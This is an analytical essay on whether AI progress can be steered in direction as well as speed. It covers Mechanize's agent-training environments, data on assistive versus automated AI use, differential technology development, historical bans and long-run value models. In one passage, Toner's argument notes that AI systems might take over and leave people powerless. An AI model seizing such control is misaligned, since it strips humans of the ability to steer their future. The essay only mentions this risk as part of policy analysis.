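Some critics think Mechanize is choosing a direction for AI as well as speeding it up, although the company denies that there is a direction to choose. Mechanize makes training environments, in which AI models practise tasks from real jobs. Which environments it sells can affect which jobs AI learns first, and whether a model learns to finish a task alone or to ask for help. Drago similarly says that Mechanize is speeding up full automation before anyone has invented competitive tools that keep people involved.

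The critics support their case with moments when history depended on one person. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A nuclear war would have changed the course of technology. But this doesn't show that smaller decisions, such as which training environment to sell, have lasting effects. Those effects might fade, or competition might cancel them.

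### Why agents might replace assistants anyway

Barnett and colleagues argue that competition would cancel such changes in direction. They call the choice between AI tools that assist workers and agents that do entire jobs a "false choice". They accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect agents to be so much more competitive that both paths lead to agents doing entire jobs.

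Their example is cleaning rooms. One way to improve cleaning is to give a worker a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, but a person still has to be in every room. Another is to build a robot that cleans by itself, which lets a manufacturer build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

Some invented prices show why this argument is strong. A cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so each room costs $10. If better tools let her clean four, each room costs $5. However cheap the tools become, the cost can't fall below $5 unless she works even faster. A robot that cleans four rooms an hour and costs $40 an hour to run can't compete with her. But if its running cost falls to $8 an hour, each room costs $2, and she would have to clean ten rooms an hour to match it.

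The argument can fail if the robot makes expensive mistakes. If it causes $100 of damage in one room out of twenty, that adds $5 per room, for a total of $7, and the cleaner with good tools is cheaper again. People may also keep a job because customers want a human or the law requires one. Barnett and colleagues can reply that robots will make fewer mistakes over time. That is probably true of cleaning, but less obvious for work where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

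Whether the branches rejoin matters a lot for wages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and others in which, when AI fully automates a task, all the wages paid for it go to the owners of capital. In one scenario for 2030, AI does three quarters of its work without people, and wages in office and professional jobs end up 0.3 per cent below what they would have been without AI. In a more extreme scenario, AI fully automates 90 per cent of the tasks it touches, and those wages end up 11.5 per cent below that level. These scenarios are not forecasts, and AI also does more work overall in the extreme one, so the difference isn't only due to the mix of assistance and automation.

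### Markets for other kinds of AI

Drago thinks the shortage of talented AI researchers is one of two things that could keep the branches apart. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and reportedly accepted only when the company added another $500 million. People that scarce can affect what gets built by choosing where to work.

The other is what he calls a countermarket, in which a technology's harmful effects create demand for something to counteract them. As companies automate jobs, workers will want tools that keep them competitive. There are far more workers than companies, so the makers of these tools would have more customers, get feedback sooner and improve faster. Solar panels followed a similar learning curve and became cheap as manufacturers made more of them.

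Drago admits that assistive AI may not stay cost-competitive on every task forever. He also thinks timing matters, because workers can pay for assistive tools only while they still earn good wages. If companies automate too many jobs first, the market for these tools could disappear before they are good enough. In his argument, speed therefore directly affects direction, because the outcome could depend on whether assistive or automating AI matures first.

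The comparison with solar power is weak because a solar panel and a coal plant are different machines, so experience with one does little to improve the other. An AI assistant and an AI agent often run on the same model, and a company that improves the model for assistants will probably improve its agents too. The argument from scarce talent will also weaken if AI takes over more of the research. Still, a shared model makes it easy to move between the branches in either direction, so early lock-in to agents is also less likely.

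Drago suggests three kinds of AI that developers could favour:

- models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person alone, which is what his own company works on
- cheap models that individuals and small firms run on equipment they control
- narrow systems that are superhuman in one field, such as AlphaFold

Not all of these are on the assistive side of Mechanize's fork. A model loyal to one person could be a fully autonomous agent that does that person's whole job. It would differ in who controls it and who gets the income. AI can therefore take different paths in who owns it, even if it follows a single path in how much work it takes over. The argument about cleaning robots doesn't cover ownership.

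*Keep The Future Human* instead proposes dividing AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and ruling out those that are strong in all three. That leaves "oracles" that answer questions without acting, as well as narrow systems and general systems that don't exceed human level. The essay warns that a tool, such as a chainsaw, isn't automatically safe. Like Drago's list, it shows that other routes exist, but not that people would choose them if full agents were cheaper.

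### How people used AI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed public figures on assistive and autonomous use. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no input, and as augmented if the user learns something, works through the task with the model or asks for feedback.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about half of conversations on its Claude.ai website. Automation had just overtaken augmentation on the website, but by November 2025 augmentation led again, with 52 per cent of conversations augmented and 45 per cent automated, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53 per cent, PPC Land reports. Automation also fell sharply in the business data, though this reflected a change in how workflows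 were classified.

These figures seem to support Drago, since assistance stayed about as common for months while the models improved, but they cover people who chose to chat. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks, with Claude Code, an agent that works on a user's files. When people asked for a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

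The report rates the model's autonomy from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Most of the gap remained even when both products used the same mid-sized model. So how much people delegate depends partly on product design, which the company chooses. A steady share of assistance on a chat site could also hide a general move towards agents, if people who want to delegate go elsewhere.

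"Automated" also covers more than replacing a worker. Anthropic's definition includes asking for an email and then for a more casual version. In the June report's survey, over half of respondents hoped that in ten years they would work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so users didn't see a simple choice between the two branches. Those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were Claude users who chose to take part, so the general public may feel differently.

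As agents became common at Anthropic, human attention became the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

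This supports a central step in Mechanize's argument. When expensive agents spend most of their time waiting for people, companies have a strong reason to remove the people. But it also shows that Anthropic, which has better access to its agents than anyone else, still thought human input was worth waiting for. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. Claude led 26 per cent, so collaboration accounted for well over half of the work.

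Other companies show a similar mixture. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises interviews by Anthropic's economists with people at 58 of the company's American customers. Of 100 internal tools the interviewees had built with AI, 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand. Yet only two companies said AI had eliminated a role completely and put someone out of work, though about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Companies can thus automate many tasks without automating a whole job, at least for a while.

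None of this settles the dispute, because Barnett and colleagues also expect assistance to be common at first. A better test would follow the same tasks for several years. If people stop checking the work once agents become reliable, and don't resume, the two paths are converging on automation. If people keep working alongside AI on tasks it could do alone at lower cost, the market for assistance that Drago describes is real.

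### Speed as a political goal

Effective accelerationists treat speed as a goal in itself. They want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible, and often describe anyone who disagrees as an enemy of technology. Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this misdescribes the dispute. She points out in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* that many people who worry about AI safety are enthusiastic about technology and comfortable with risky bets.

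Toner prefers a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner thinks some AI safety proposals lean towards stasis. Her examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, efforts to keep dangerous AI in few hands, and a short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models.

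But she argues that advanced AI could also end dynamism. People might use it to seize power and keep it, AI systems might take over, or humans might gradually lose the ability to steer their own future. She wouldn't call an economy dynamic if AI systems did the inventing and competing while people were powerless. She favours measures such as transparency, outside audits, whistleblower protection and (with some precautions) open models, though she says she doesn't really have solutions.

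Toner distinguishes speed from openness to different futures. Ten companies racing to build the same kind of agent could move very fast while exploring few alternatives. A single licensed project could explore even fewer. Someone who values dynamism should therefore care about Grace's other hills, and can't assume they will still be reachable if we take the fastest route.

One reply is that even if most of this is right, speed can destroy the conditions dynamism needs. Postrel's own rules require lasting commitments and a framework in which people can set up their own competing rules, and both take time. Two firms that deal with each other repeatedly under stable rules can learn to cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. But if the rewards change every round, they can't learn what to expect.

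The same reply distinguishes building more of what people already understand, such as houses and power lines, from developing technologies that change many things at once. The car, for example, changed courtship as well as transport, because young couples could get away from their neighbours. On this view, someone can consistently want faster housing construction and slower AI development. A moderate speed for everything would be a poor compromise, since it would delay the houses and might still be too fast for AI.

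This is a useful correction to the idea that all progress speeds up or slows down together, but it doesn't solve Toner's problem. Somebody needs enough power to hold AI developers back, and she fears concentrated power. The reply's proposal would require collective consent before anyone builds AI smarter than humans, but it leaves open how people would give or withhold that consent.

### When a single speed is a fair approximation

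We can still reasonably talk about one speed when everything else that matters keeps up with whatever people are speeding up. If safeguards close half of any gap each year, as in the last row of the table, then the gap from a one-unit jump in capability shrinks to about a thousandth of a unit after ten years. A jump ten years before a dangerous system arrives is therefore almost a pure time shift, while the same jump one year before leaves half the gap open.

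A single speed can also be enough to answer a question about dates. For example, Christiano guessed that his research brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That guess doesn't cover whether RLHF made the resulting systems easier to control.

A very small speedup changes AI's direction very little. If capability jumps by 0.01 units and safeguards gain one unit a year, safeguards are at 4.99 when capability reaches 5. But if a hundred teams each add a jump of that size, safeguards are only at 4. So a team can be right that it brought AI forward only slightly, even when the industry as a whole is bringing it forward much more.

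## Whether people can choose the order of technologies

When a hundred teams each push capability slightly ahead of safeguards, they change AI's direction without anyone choosing the result. Differential technology development means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a short passage of a 2002 paper. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes and criticises that passage paragraph by paragraph.

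Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer might be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on destructive nanobots that replicate in the wild could be fatal. He argued that people can still affect how fast each technology develops, and potentially which comes first, so they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons.

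### The same end point in a different order

Bostrom accepted much of the single-path view when he conjectured that, unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg notes that this conjecture in a sense denies path dependence in the long run. But he thinks the order in which technologies arrive is often a matter of chance and can strongly affect how dangerous they are.

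Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 2040 and the defence against it in 2046, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster in each year when only the dangerous one exists.

| | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 2040 | 2046 | 6 | 26% |
| Both two years earlier | 2038 | 2044 | 6 | 26% |
| Defence four years earlier | 2040 | 2042 | 2 | 10% |
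| Danger four years later | 2044 | 2046 | 2 | 10% |
| Double pace from 2030 | 2035 | 2038 | 3 | 14% |

People have both technologies by 2046 in every row. Bringing both forward by two years does not reduce the risk, while moving either one by four years cuts it by more than half. Doubling the pace of everything also reduces the risk, because it halves the time people spend exposed. This is an argument for speeding up everything, but only if the defence also reaches people twice as fast. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, doubts that it would, because defending a whole society usually depends on institutions, which change more slowly than technology.

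Barnett and colleagues claim only that the order is "roughly" fixed. Swapping two inventions that would have come six years apart hardly contradicts this, but it could decide whether a disaster happens. So even if the single-path view is approximately right, it doesn't show that trying to change the order is pointless.

People can steer technology only if the order of inventions isn't fixed. Drago argues that nothing forces tools for cyberattack to come before tools for cyberdefence, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. This is true of many pairs, but some defences can be developed only after the threat exists, as when a vaccine maker has to know something about the germ. Sandberg gives the example that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. This is plausible for smallpox, because inoculation requires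 no microscope or germ theory and people in China practised it by 1549. But Europeans would also have had to offer it to the people they were conquering.

Nielsen also doubts that technology has a fixed end point. The number of possible designs grows so fast as technology gets more complex that people will never invent most of them. Sandberg accepts this but calls the objection uninteresting, because he thinks capabilities are what matter. A computer, for example, can use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors as its switches. This is the same disagreement about detail as with the 21 ways to fly. The details often matter for safety, because two designs with the same use can differ in how easily a small group could misuse them.

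### Which technologies to speed up

Bostrom's category of "beneficial" technologies was very broad. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, narrowed it to technologies that reduce a specific risk from another technology. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job with less risk, and their model case is low-emission energy. These distinctions are useful only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable".

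Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition. He calls his approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and set it out in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) again argues that people should build technologies that favour defence over attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. His condition would probably exclude some of Bostrom's 2002 recommendations, which listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk.

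The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies the idea to AI in *Preparing for Launch*, which argues that where and in what order AI capabilities develop may matter as much as which ones develop. Progress is fastest where there is plenty of training data and few real-world bottlenecks, so releasing the right data could change which capability comes first. An AI that can break into computer systems can also find and repair their weaknesses, and IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough in such fields. It is less hopeful about biology, where a pandemic could spread faster than anyone could install new defences, and also wants limits on access there.

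IFP supports its case with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, which IFP estimates was more than ten times the normal speed. This is good evidence that governments can speed up a defence, but weaker evidence that they can choose the order of technologies in advance, because the virus had already arrived and companies worldwide wanted to make a vaccine.

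IFP also criticises the original idea for looking only at risks. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Delaying these technologies to avoid a small risk could easily do more harm than good. IFP has since invited proposals to build what America needs for a future with advanced AI but won't build fast enough by default.

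### Telling protection from danger

Nielsen's main objection is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies are protective. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States more willing to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person alter the climate. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) among the technologies worth hurrying, partly because it could help the world survive nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call hurrying superintelligence differential technology development, and wonders how much the label depends on which danger people are discussing.

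Even research with a clear aim produces results that can be used for other purposes. Nielsen calls a deep enough understanding of reality "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Gene therapy researchers use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, so they have to learn how a virus can evade the immune system, which someone designing a pandemic would also want to know.

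Developers can try to leave out the dangerous part of a technology. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model for biology, on about 128,000 genomes but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model was then very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But Arc released the model and its training code openly, and Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo the precaution by training the model further on the excluded viruses.

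Spillover reduces the value of protective work but does not necessarily cancel it. If a research programme brings the defence in the table forward by four years and the danger by three, people are exposed for five years instead of six, and the chance of disaster falls only from 26 to 23 per cent. If the programme brought the danger forward by five years instead, it would make things worse. The dispute over Christiano's work on RLHF was partly about whether this had happened.

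The problem seems smaller for protective work that needs little new understanding of the threat. Nielsen accepts that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft are clear examples of differential technology development. He notes that the United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, and that it protects buildings instead of trying to make matches safe. An arsonist can learn almost nothing from a better sprinkler. For harder cases, he suggests that independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly reconsider whether a line of research is still protective.

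### Five attempts to steer a technology

| Technology | Who acted | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Governments funded research and subsidised buyers | Panels became cheap enough to compete with coal and gas | Since the 1970s |
| Civil nuclear power | Regulators and protesters, especially in America | American companies started almost no new reactors | From the late 1970s to 2013 |
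| Human cloning | Many governments banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | There has been no confirmed birth of a cloned person | About 30 years so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments guarded materials and put pressure on other countries | Nine countries have them, far fewer than could | Since the 1940s |
| Strong encryption | The American government restricted exports and promoted a chip with a back door | It spread anyway | Most of the 1990s |

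Drago's main example is solar power, which governments and investors paid for while it was too expensive to compete. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers a high price for twenty years. The price of panels fell by more than 99 per cent between 1976 and 2019. Drago exaggerates when he says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the figure for 2024 was about a third. The subsidies very likely made solar power cheap sooner, because manufacturers got better at making panels as they made more of them. But this is an example of speeding a technology up, so it is weak evidence about whether people can hold one back.

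American opponents of nuclear power did hold it back, though existing reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity and France kept building them. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was easy because people could burn coal and gas instead. Nielsen concludes that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on how people treat it, since opposition made new types of reactor so expensive to develop that companies left many designs unexplored without anyone having to prohibit them.

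Cloning is weak evidence for either side. Sandberg thinks the bans have held only because very few people want to clone anyone. Gene editing was harder to control. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited without state oversight.

Restraint did not stop the invention of nuclear weapons, but it slowed their spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. IFP says that proliferation has consistently been slower than most experts expected. Sandberg attributes this to political pressure and the difficulty of making bomb material, which takes large, expensive facilities.

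Barnett and colleagues say that the American campaign against strong encryption collapsed within five years. This is about right for a chip with a back door, which the government announced in 1993 and soon abandoned, but the main export restrictions lasted until 2000. The restrictions failed to stop strong encryption, but they left a lasting flaw in the internet. To comply with them, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into software sold abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

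Sandberg's longer list of bans, which runs from margarine to blinding lasers, suggests when bans work, though none of those he reviewed worked completely. Bans tend to hold if the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in private, the rewards are high, or many parties have a say.

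AI has features from both sides of this list. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, like nuclear material. But the rewards are enormous, and several countries and companies are competing for them. The finished model is also a file that people can copy, like encryption software. Restraint is therefore more likely to work before somebody trains a dangerous model than after it has leaked.

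### The decisive-advantage rule

Barnett and colleagues explain such cases with their rule that nobody can stop a technology whose benefits are fast and overwhelming. Nuclear power had substitutes, and they think cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to bring a meaningful advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Under this rule, governments can delay or regulate a technology with fast and overwhelming benefits, but they can't do without it entirely.

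Drago calls this position unfalsifiable because its proponents judge how useful a technology is by whether and when people developed it. If nobody built something, they conclude that it can't have offered a decisive advantage.

He is partly right. We can see that coal plants produce electricity without knowing what happened to nuclear power, so the rule isn't circular in principle. But Barnett and colleagues classified their cases after they knew the results, and they never define "quick". A country that cloned its most brilliant scientists might gain a great deal once the clones grew up, in about 25 years, so whether cloning is an exception to the rule depends on whether 25 years counts as quick.

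In a fair test, experts would first list the technologies that several rival countries know how to build, that have no close substitute and that would bring a large advantage within ten years. If one of them remained unbuilt thirty years later, and inspectors were confident that nobody had a secret programme, that would count strongly against the rule. None of the five cases comes close to meeting these conditions, so the rule hasn't been refuted, but mostly because it hasn't been put to a hard test.

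Barnett and colleagues also predict that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. Countries that have given up a powerful technology on their own can test this kind of claim. Sweden abandoned its plans for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and around 1990 South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Sweden remained rich and independent. A defender of the claim could reply that American power protected Sweden anyway, so an ally's weapons substituted for its own. Similarly, if a country could buy the benefits of AI from abroad, refusing to develop AI would set it back less than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

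The size of an advantage also depends on the risks that come with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. This is only a model, but it shows that competition doesn't always force rivals to take a shared risk. Their choices also depend on how hostile they are, which diplomacy can change.

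### Technologies that nobody finished

The historical record probably makes successful restraint look rarer than it is, because a failed ban leaves products, court cases and smugglers, while a project that someone quietly drops because it seems too dangerous may leave only a memo. Suppose people try to stop 100 technologies and succeed with 40. If historians notice all the failures but only one success in ten, they will count 60 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that restraint works about 6 per cent of the time instead of 40.

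Secrecy makes this worse. Under a 1952 law, the American government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would threaten national security. Sandberg reports that such orders seem to have kept technologies out of public view and led to fewer later inventions based on them, even after the government lifted the orders.

But hidden projects can also make restraint look more successful than it was. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades, so anyone who counted the treaty as a success in 1980 was wrong. Many abandoned projects would also have failed even if nobody had held back. In 1977 countries agreed not to use weather modification as a weapon, but Sandberg notes that the technology was unreliable and still has no real military use. Grace is right that the world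 pursues few of the technologies it could, but many of those it doesn't pursue aren't worth having.

The best evidence would be records made while each project still looked promising, showing what its backers expected and why they stopped. Without such records, we can tell from the known cases that restraint sometimes works, but not how often.

Sandberg suggests that bans do more to slow research and business than to eliminate a technology. Researchers usually work openly and need grants, and companies avoid lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law. Drug laws, for example, sharply reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, while illegal producers kept inventing new ones. A delay may be enough for someone who wants to change the order of technologies, but a ban can also leave the least careful people leading the technology's development.

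### Single decisions and better coordination

People who doubt determinism often point to Petrov and the false alarm of 1983. Nielsen adds Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nielsen says each man prevented a full-scale nuclear war. This may be too strong, since other people might also have stepped in, though relying on that would be dangerous.

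Both men show how much history can depend on one person, but they are much weaker evidence about the order of technologies. Bostrom's conjecture makes an exception if research effectively stops, and a nuclear war might have stopped it. Someone who believes in a fixed order of inventions can therefore accept that Petrov may have saved civilisation and still think that later inventions came in that order. A decision counts against a fixed order only if it changed which technology came first and nobody else was about to make the same change.

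President Kennedy's decision to send people to the moon is a better example. The market would not have paid for it in the 1960s. Drago notes that the programme also gave the makers of integrated circuits an early market. The last Apollo crew left the moon in 1972, and nobody landed there again for more than fifty years, so the technology came well before lasting demand for it. But Kennedy was competing with the Soviet Union, and another president might have done something similar.

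Drago makes the larger claim that we are decades closer to general intelligence because Google chose to publish its work on the transformer, donors funded the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He offers little support for so large a figure. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about ChatGPT, but both estimated that it sped up AI by weeks.

In his reply to Mechanize, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but objects that the determinist argument ignores the possibility that this could change. A civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its path through the technology tree. Coordination matters here because, in the argument of Barnett and colleagues, competition fixes the end point. If rivals could check that everyone else was holding back, they could hold back too without falling behind.

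There is some precedent for countries coordinating to give up a technology. Under a treaty signed in 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though industry had substitutes. Coordination that covers only some countries is riskier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that if only the more thoughtful people slow down, they are less likely to win the race. It still guesses that this matters less than how fast the world as a whole is moving, and that slower American work on military technology would reduce the pressure on other countries.

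One critic of Kulveit's reply doubted that coordination was improving, and argued that even if it is, the change could take 100 to 500 years, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50. Kulveit describes a race between people building coordination tools and people building AI that makes human labour worthless. His answer therefore also depends on the order of technologies, because the coordination tools would have to come first.

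## What speed and direction are worth in the long run

People who try to change the order in which technologies arrive usually have to accept some delay, because they hold back a dangerous technology or wait for a defence against it. How much harm that delay does depends on how far ahead we look and whose welfare we count.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many fewer people would live because of delay in the most extreme case, where humanity eventually settles other galaxies. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that computers running on one star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The stars could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time, so each century of delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological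 humans count, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

The total view judges a future by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Bostrom argued that anyone who holds this view should put reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe far ahead of speed, even though the view seems to make speed more important than almost anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years at a steady level, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of the total.

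This comparison depends on how long the future lasts relative to the delay, not on the huge population figures. If each star could support only a thousandth as many people, the losses from delay and from catastrophe would both be a thousandth as large. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from settling space late. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use the term for the loss from never settling it.

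Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain every important basic capability unless research stops, supports the same conclusion. If it is true, speeding up research brings those capabilities sooner but adds none that humanity would otherwise have lacked, while a catastrophe that permanently ended research could deprive humanity of all of them. The conjecture does not settle when the capabilities arrive, in what order, who controls them, or whether people use them well or badly.

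### The future as an area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, developed a general method for such comparisons. He imagines a graph with time along the bottom and the value of human life at each moment on the vertical axis. If *v*(*t*) is the height of the curve at time *t*, and humanity's future ends at time *τ*, the total value of the future is the area under the curve:

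*V* = ∫₀^*τ* *v*(*t*) d*t*

This equals the average height of the curve multiplied by the length of the future. The method works with many ideas of what is valuable, as long as we can measure value at least roughly and add it up across time. It gives a happy year the same weight whenever it occurs. It leaves out moral considerations other than value, such as rules that people should never break.

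If all progress comes a year early, the whole curve moves one year to the left. Since the curve has generally risen, nearly every later year seems better than it would have been. But the shift also removes one year at about the present level. An extra year at the final level replaces it if humanity's end date is fixed, for instance because the sun burns out, but nothing replaces it if the end also comes a year early. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that you reach the best tracks sooner but hear less music.

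Suppose the level is 1 unit a year now, rises steadily to 10 over the next thousand years, and stays there until the future ends a million years from now. The future is then worth about 10 million units.

| Change | Effect in units | Effect in years at the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one year earlier, same end date | +9 | +0.9 |
| Everything one year earlier, including the end | −1 | −0.1 |
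| Everything 1% faster from now on, same end date | +45 | +4.5 |
| Everything 1% faster from now on, including the end | −99,000 | −9,900 |
| Every year 1% better | +100,000 | +10,000 |

Bringing progress forward by one year gains at most one year at the final level, however long the future lasts. A 1 per cent improvement held for a million years gains the equivalent of 10,000 years at that level, and ten times as much if the future is ten times as long. A permanently faster pace is the worst change in the table if it also brings the end closer, because people then spend about 1 per cent less time at every level, including the best one.

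A better chance of survival can be worth about as much as a lasting improvement. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, raising it to 81 per cent adds about 100,000 units in expectation. For a million-year future, Ord estimates that a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. The improvement in survival seems much easier to achieve, since he thinks a one-year advance might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

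Humanity's end might come from outside, as with an asteroid or a supervolcano, or from progress itself, through war with new weapons or the exhaustion of resources. Ord doesn't claim to know which is more likely, and he says he is not arguing that progress is bad. In the example, an advance is good on average if the chance that the end date is fixed is more than 10 per cent, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

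A stronger long-run argument for speed concerns dangers that last only until people have the technology to deal with them. If humanity runs some risk of extinction every year until then, getting the technology a year earlier avoids a year of risk. Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. In the example, avoiding a year of that risk would be worth up to 100 units, far more than the 9 from a simple advance. If the yearly risk from existing weapons were 1 in 10,000 and new technology could end it, avoiding a year of it would be worth 1,000 units.

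But this gain disappears if hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe from the new technology by just 1 in 10,000. Ord thinks progress seems to be introducing larger risks than the natural ones it could remove. The argument for speed therefore works only for technologies that remove more danger than they bring, which is also the condition for differential technology development.

### Improvements that would have come anyway

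Ord credits the term "trajectory change" to a 2013 thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The term means a change in where humanity is going rather than how soon it gets there, so it covers a lasting improvement in the level of the curve but not a one-year advance.

The single-path view leaves little room for trajectory changes, because it implies that somebody else would eventually make most improvements. In the example, a permanent 1 per cent improvement at the final level is worth about 100,000 units. If others would have made the same improvement fifty years later, it is worth only 5 units. Ord thinks this objection applies to farming, which arose independently several times, but may not apply to the phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once.

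This objection is easier to answer for preventing extinction than for any invention, because nobody can reverse an extinction later. People can also know that the effect would last without forecasting the next million years. They only need to identify a danger in their own time and reduce it.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter about as much as survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it does, can expect a future 10 per cent as good as the best achievable one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent), or 36 times as much.

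The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which nobody can measure. If surviving futures would already be 90 per cent as good as possible, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points and perfecting those futures only 8. MacAskill says his own estimates are close to the original numbers, but he is not confident that improving the future should take priority, because it may be much harder.

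### What could make early differences last

Most differences between societies eventually fade because rulers die, technologies change and rivals take over. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken these forces.

| What usually undoes early differences | What could stop this |
|---|---|
| Rulers die, and new generations have different values | Digital minds or people who live indefinitely, and technology for choosing what the next generation values |
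| Institutions drift away from their founders' intentions | AI that enforces a constitution and checks its own interpretation against stored copies of its original self |
| People change their minds | Technology that lets people fix their own beliefs |
| New technology upsets existing powers | A point at which people have already invented everything important |
| Rivals compete with those in power or conquer them | A single world government, or weapons that make defence much easier than attack |

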